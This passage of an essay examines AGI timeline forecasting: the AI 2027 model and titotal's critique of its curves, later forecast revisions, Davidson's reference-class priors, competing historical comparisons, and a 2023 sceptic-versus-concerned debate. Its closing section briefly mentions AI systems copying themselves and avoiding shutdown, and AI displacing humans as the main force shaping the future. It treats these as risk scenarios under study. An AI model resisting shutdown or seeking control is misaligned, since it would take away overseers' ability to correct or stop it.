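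Alexander does use a past case to estimate how long AGI would take to spread through the economy. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most of them. AI has so far spread faster than computers did at the same stage, so his median estimate is ten years. One case is a very small reference class, but he starts from it and then adjusts, in the order Tetlock and Gardner recommend.

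### The AI 2027 model

Forecasters who start from direct evidence must choose which trend to extend and what curve to fit to it. These choices can matter as much as the reference class, as a dispute over AI 2027 showed. AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among its authors. *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028, says that other authors expected later dates, and suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

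The authors published the scenario with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best company engineers do, much faster and more cheaply. One version began with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months, then estimated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set that threshold at ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half.

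The authors put at least 40% on a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The physicist who writes as titotal pointed out what follows from this. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. Even an endless series of such doublings takes a limited time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) reports that one user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a median arrival date of 2035. AI 2027's forecasters had not explained why they chose 10%, or allowed for uncertainty in it.

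In the code for a second version of the model, each forecaster chose the date when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, although the model appeared to rest on a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The fitted curve put that date between early 2026 and early 2027, with 80% confidence, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

titotal then drew six curves that could each claim to fit the time-horizon data, if one allowed plausible reasons for ignoring some points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away, or never. titotal endorsed none of them and advised people to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

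The authors had paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and in December 2025 they published a long reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, along with some smaller improvements, had moved one version's median date for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's parameters, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors agreed that many curves fit the data, but still expected doublings in task length to speed up. They argued that going from tasks of 1,000 years to tasks of 2,000 years should require fewer new skills than going from one minute to two, because very long tasks mostly repeat the same planning and error-correction.

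They also defended using weak models, arguing that someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about when AGI will arrive, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought much of the dispute was about how closely a model should match past data. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, he welcomed titotal's challenge but thought it demanded too close a match in several places.

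The authors' defence is reasonable for a model that sets out its guesses so that others can criticise them, and criticism did improve this one. It is less convincing as a reason to prefer direct evidence to base rates, because fixing bugs and design flaws alone moved the answer by more than two years, which shows how loosely the data had constrained it.

### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has published its members' past forecasts, so their revisions are easy to follow. The table gives the median year in which Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AGI. The project now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but some earlier forecasts used other definitions.

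| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2021 the two were 31 years apart, and by April 2025 they were three years apart. Lifland did nearly all the moving.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts later during the rest of 2025. Lifland did so partly because of the corrections to the model, and Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat behind the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) described a similar swing across the field, with forecasts shortening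 in early 2025 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then lengthening in the second half of the year to beyond where they had started.

The forecasts changed direction again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because new measurements showed time horizons doubling faster than the group had thought. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he considered necessary for automating coding from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut was the kind of personal judgment that titotal had criticised.

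A much larger revision followed in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in the project's most aggressive model. The authors now thought that an AI system able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

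The model's miss resembles the superforecasters' miss on the Olympiad gold medal, although the gold medal was a definite result and METR's figure is an uncertain estimate (METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate). The AI Futures Project has now erred in both directions. Its scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, and its model predicted slower progress than occurred in 2026. Its members revised their forecasts quickly each time, as direct evidence should allow, but this also means that any one of their dates may soon change.

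Other forecasters also shortened their timelines after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected several of these revisions, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030, and noted that many sceptics remained. One of these sceptics had already written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the report covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI to arrive late usually think that progress after that will depend on other things, such as collecting data in fields outside AI research. METR's report has no evidence on whether they are right.

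## What transformative AI should be compared with

A forecaster who wants to check direct evidence about AI against history must choose which history to use. Good Judgment's superforecasters used 75 years of missed predictions about AI, Murray used US economic growth since 1929, and Alexander used the spread of personal computers. All three comparisons are reasonable, but they lead to different forecasts.

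### The reference class problem

Any event belongs to many classes, and an outcome can be common in one and rare in another. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons will die within ten years. The death rate for smokers of that age is higher than the rate for all 60-year-olds, and the rate for runners is lower. Narrowing the class to people who share more of these features helps only until there are too few people to estimate a reliable rate.

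Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it arises for versions of all the main interpretations of probability, though many philosophers had thought it arose only when probability is defined as a frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a personal degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which facts should guide that belief.

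An insurer with a million policies can compare its predictions with the actual deaths among smokers, runners and other groups, and correct the predictions that were wrong. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. The arrival of AGI is an individual case, and data on how often something happened in each class can't show which class to use.

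### Estimating AGI's arrival from the years without it

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a forecast almost entirely from several reference classes. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI. Since then, this person has learned only how many resources went into AI research each year and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by a later date. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

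In the simplest version, every year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses a probability p for the first year and lowers it as the failures accumulate. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is:

1 ÷ (1/p + n)

The chance of success at some point in the next k years works out as:

k ÷ (1/p + n + k − 1)

Laplace's law estimates the chance of an event from past successes and failures, starting from a 1/2 chance of success in the first year. By the end of 2020, 64 years of attempts had failed, so the law implied a 1 in 66 chance that AGI would arrive in 2021. For the 16 years to the end of 2036, it implied a chance of 16/81, or about 20%.

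Davidson considered this far too optimistic. Under the same rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%, and ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. His central value for p was 1/300, which implies an even chance of success in roughly the first 300 years. With that value, the rule gives a probability of 16/379, or about 4%, for AGI by 2036.

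With p that low, the long wait for AGI is only weak evidence against it arriving soon. Sixty-four years of failure reduce the annual chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because someone who expected the project to take centuries would not have expected success by now. A forecaster who uses this model and gets much less than 5% by 2036 is relying mainly on a prior belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. This point only partly applies to the superforecasters' argument, which was about failed predictions, because people could be bad at predicting AGI even if the wait was unsurprising.

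If nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years, with ten left until the end of 2036. The estimate for 2036 then falls to 10/379, or 2.6%, with Davidson's p, and to 10/81, or 12%, with Laplace's. Some decline makes sense because less time remains, and Davidson's p still gives about 4% over a new period of 16 years. But the estimate for 2036 would fall by the same amount even if AI systems had not improved since 2020.

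Davidson meant the result as a starting point for updating on other evidence, and he listed the fact that the model does not account for progress among its weaknesses. In 2021 he thought this omission made the near-term probabilities too high, because the best AI systems were so far from AGI. By late 2026, the omission more likely makes them too low.

### Where the first-year chance comes from

Davidson used four reference classes to choose p. The table shows the value of p that each suggests and the resulting probability of AGI by 2036 if the count stops at 2020.

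| Reference class | Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Below 9%, perhaps below 4% | Weakly informative |
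| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% | Least informative |

The class he trusted most contained 11 past achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years. All 11 were successes, so he lowered the cautious estimate to allow for projects that failed. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably choose numbers at least three times higher or lower. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research group that studies AI trends, also stresses how much the final answer depends on this subjective choice of classes.

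Mathematical conjectures had the best data. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia to estimate that half remain unresolved after about 117 years, or roughly a 1 in 170 chance of a solution each year. People may remember an old conjecture because somebody solved it, or because it was unusually hard, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

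AI has since changed this base rate. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. At the old rate, 100 problems would produce one solution about every 20 months. The two lists contain different problems, but that can hardly explain a roughly hundredfold difference. The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found in November by an Anthropic employee working with internal versions of the company's Claude models. A month earlier, OpenAI had released papers from a single model that solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note that these results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each.

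The new rate should not go into Davidson's formula, where p is the chance that the first year of AI research would produce AGI. Conjectures helped to estimate p only as evidence of how long people take to reach hard intellectual goals. The recent proofs are direct evidence about what AI can do, so they belong in the later update. They also make the other historical classes less reliable for forecasting the coming decades, since AI may speed up research on other technologies, including AI itself.

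### Counting research effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 1960 involved far fewer people and much less computing power than a year in 2020. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial in two other ways, as a 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI and as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run so far. On either definition, faster growth means more trials each year.

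The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, while the US research workforce as a whole had grown by 4.3% a year since 1930. Counting researchers' time raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting computing power raised it to 15%, partly because chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more on training. He averaged two scenarios for that estimate, with the most expensive training run by 2036 costing $100 million in one and $100 billion in the other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so the lower scenario was out of date within about two years.

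These versions respond to investment, but they still treat everything short of AGI as failure. If the largest training run becomes a thousand times bigger, that counts as nearly 700 trials, one for each successive 1% increase. Unless the result is AGI, all of them count as evidence that AGI is hard to build, even if the new system can prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for a century.

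Davidson's final estimate gave each definition of a trial a weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

Epoch AI compared this result with other forecasts in a 2023 review. Its staff preferred Davidson's model among the outside-view models and Ajeya Cotra's among the inside-view models. Davidson's had a median date after 2100, and Cotra's had a median of 2052. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and projected when developers could afford it. On average, the staff gave Cotra's model a weight of 50% and Davidson's 28%, but one person gave Davidson's 50% and another gave it 8%. The weighted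 average of all five models in the review had a median of 2089. Forecasts based on people's overall judgment, such as Samotsvety's, had a combined median of 2045.

### Electricity, growth and a new species

Davidson's reference classes are for forecasting when AGI will arrive. People also disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy and human control over the future, and they use other comparisons to answer those questions.

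The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. These are general-purpose technologies, meaning almost every industry can use them. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to reorganise buildings and production lines around it. If AI follows this pattern, its largest economic effects will take decades even if the systems improve quickly, and governments and companies will have time to adapt. That would fit the superforecasters' view that AGI could exist for years without explosive growth. The comparison is weaker for AI that can do the work of managers and engineers, because it could help redesign factories, which an electric motor couldn't do.

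Hanson compares advanced AI with the largest changes in the history of economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, about every 1,000 years after they began farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold the first time and 67-fold the second. After another jump of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

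The same history is weaker evidence of when the next jump will come. One model in Epoch AI's review extended Hanson's work, using the number of times the economy had doubled between successive jumps. It gave transformative AI an 8% chance by 2050 and 21% by 2100. The researcher David Roodman instead treated economic history as one long acceleration and fitted a curve to it. According to Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, a 2021 overview of such forecasts, Roodman's curve implies growth of more than 30% a year at some point between 2043 and 2065.

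Hanson and Roodman both model thousands of years of growth, but Hanson fits a few sudden jumps and Roodman a continuous trend. A forecaster whose data start in 1929, as Murray's did, finds neither pattern. World growth has slowed since the 1960s, which counts against simply extending Roodman's curve, though a jump like the ones in Hanson's model could follow a slow period.

A third group compares advanced AI with a new intelligent species. When humans spread across the world, large mammals died out on most continents, so people who use this comparison expect humanity to be in danger once AI is much more capable than people. The comparison doesn't indicate when that would happen, and it provides very little data, because a single species was behind the many extinctions. The cases also differ in that companies design, test and sell AI systems, whereas no mammal had any influence over how humans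 developed. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison outright, and say that both utopian and catastrophic predictions about AI tend to rely on it.

These comparisons compete only when people use different ones for the same question. Someone could use Davidson's classes to forecast the date of AGI, electricity for the first years of adoption, and a new species for what happens if AI systems start pursuing goals of their own.

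### Yudkowsky's objection and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky has argued that reference classes can't settle that kind of disagreement. In a 2010 post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he accepted that the outside view works well when a new case closely resembles many old ones, as when students estimate how long an essay will take. Superintelligence has no such set of similar cases. One person can group it with failed prophecies of a new world, another with the steady improvement of computer chips, and a third with the start of farming. Each can then claim to be taking the outside view and refuse to discuss the details. Yudkowsky thinks the only way to resolve the disagreement is to ask what caused the outcomes in each class and whether the same causes apply to AI.

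Hanson had already answered a version of this argument in a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. He said that people invent plausible causal theories far too easily, especially about things nobody has seen. He argued that theories should be tested on familiar cases with plenty of data, and that forecasters facing something unfamiliar should rely on ideas that have passed. He thought standard economic accounts of growth and innovation had passed, but Yudkowsky's theory of how an AI might rapidly improve itself had not.

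This gives forecasters a way to choose between classes, which Yudkowsky said they lacked. They can prefer a class if its defining feature has helped predict outcomes elsewhere. Hanson's own comparison doesn't do well on this test, because it rests on only two or three jumps in human history. Yudkowsky's approach does worse, because a theory about superhuman AI has no past cases to test it against. Davidson compromised by using several classes and weighting them by relevance. This keeps any one comparison from determining the forecast, but the weights still come from judgment, which was Kokotajlo's complaint about other such mixtures.

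### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In a Forecasting Research Institute project, AI sceptics and people concerned about AI tried to resolve such a disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 participants for each side. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field, while everyone in the concerned group was an expert. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two sides read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds.

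By the end of the debate, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen slightly to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Even that fall had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

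Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the claim that people hadn't engaged with the arguments, although the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant only 31. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of the gap either. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, in expectation, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

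The two sides differed far more about the longer term. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also expected that killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and that society would respond better to the danger.

These differences stemmed from two of the comparisons already described. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Sceptics generally wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems before changing their minds, and said that such demonstrations would shift their views.
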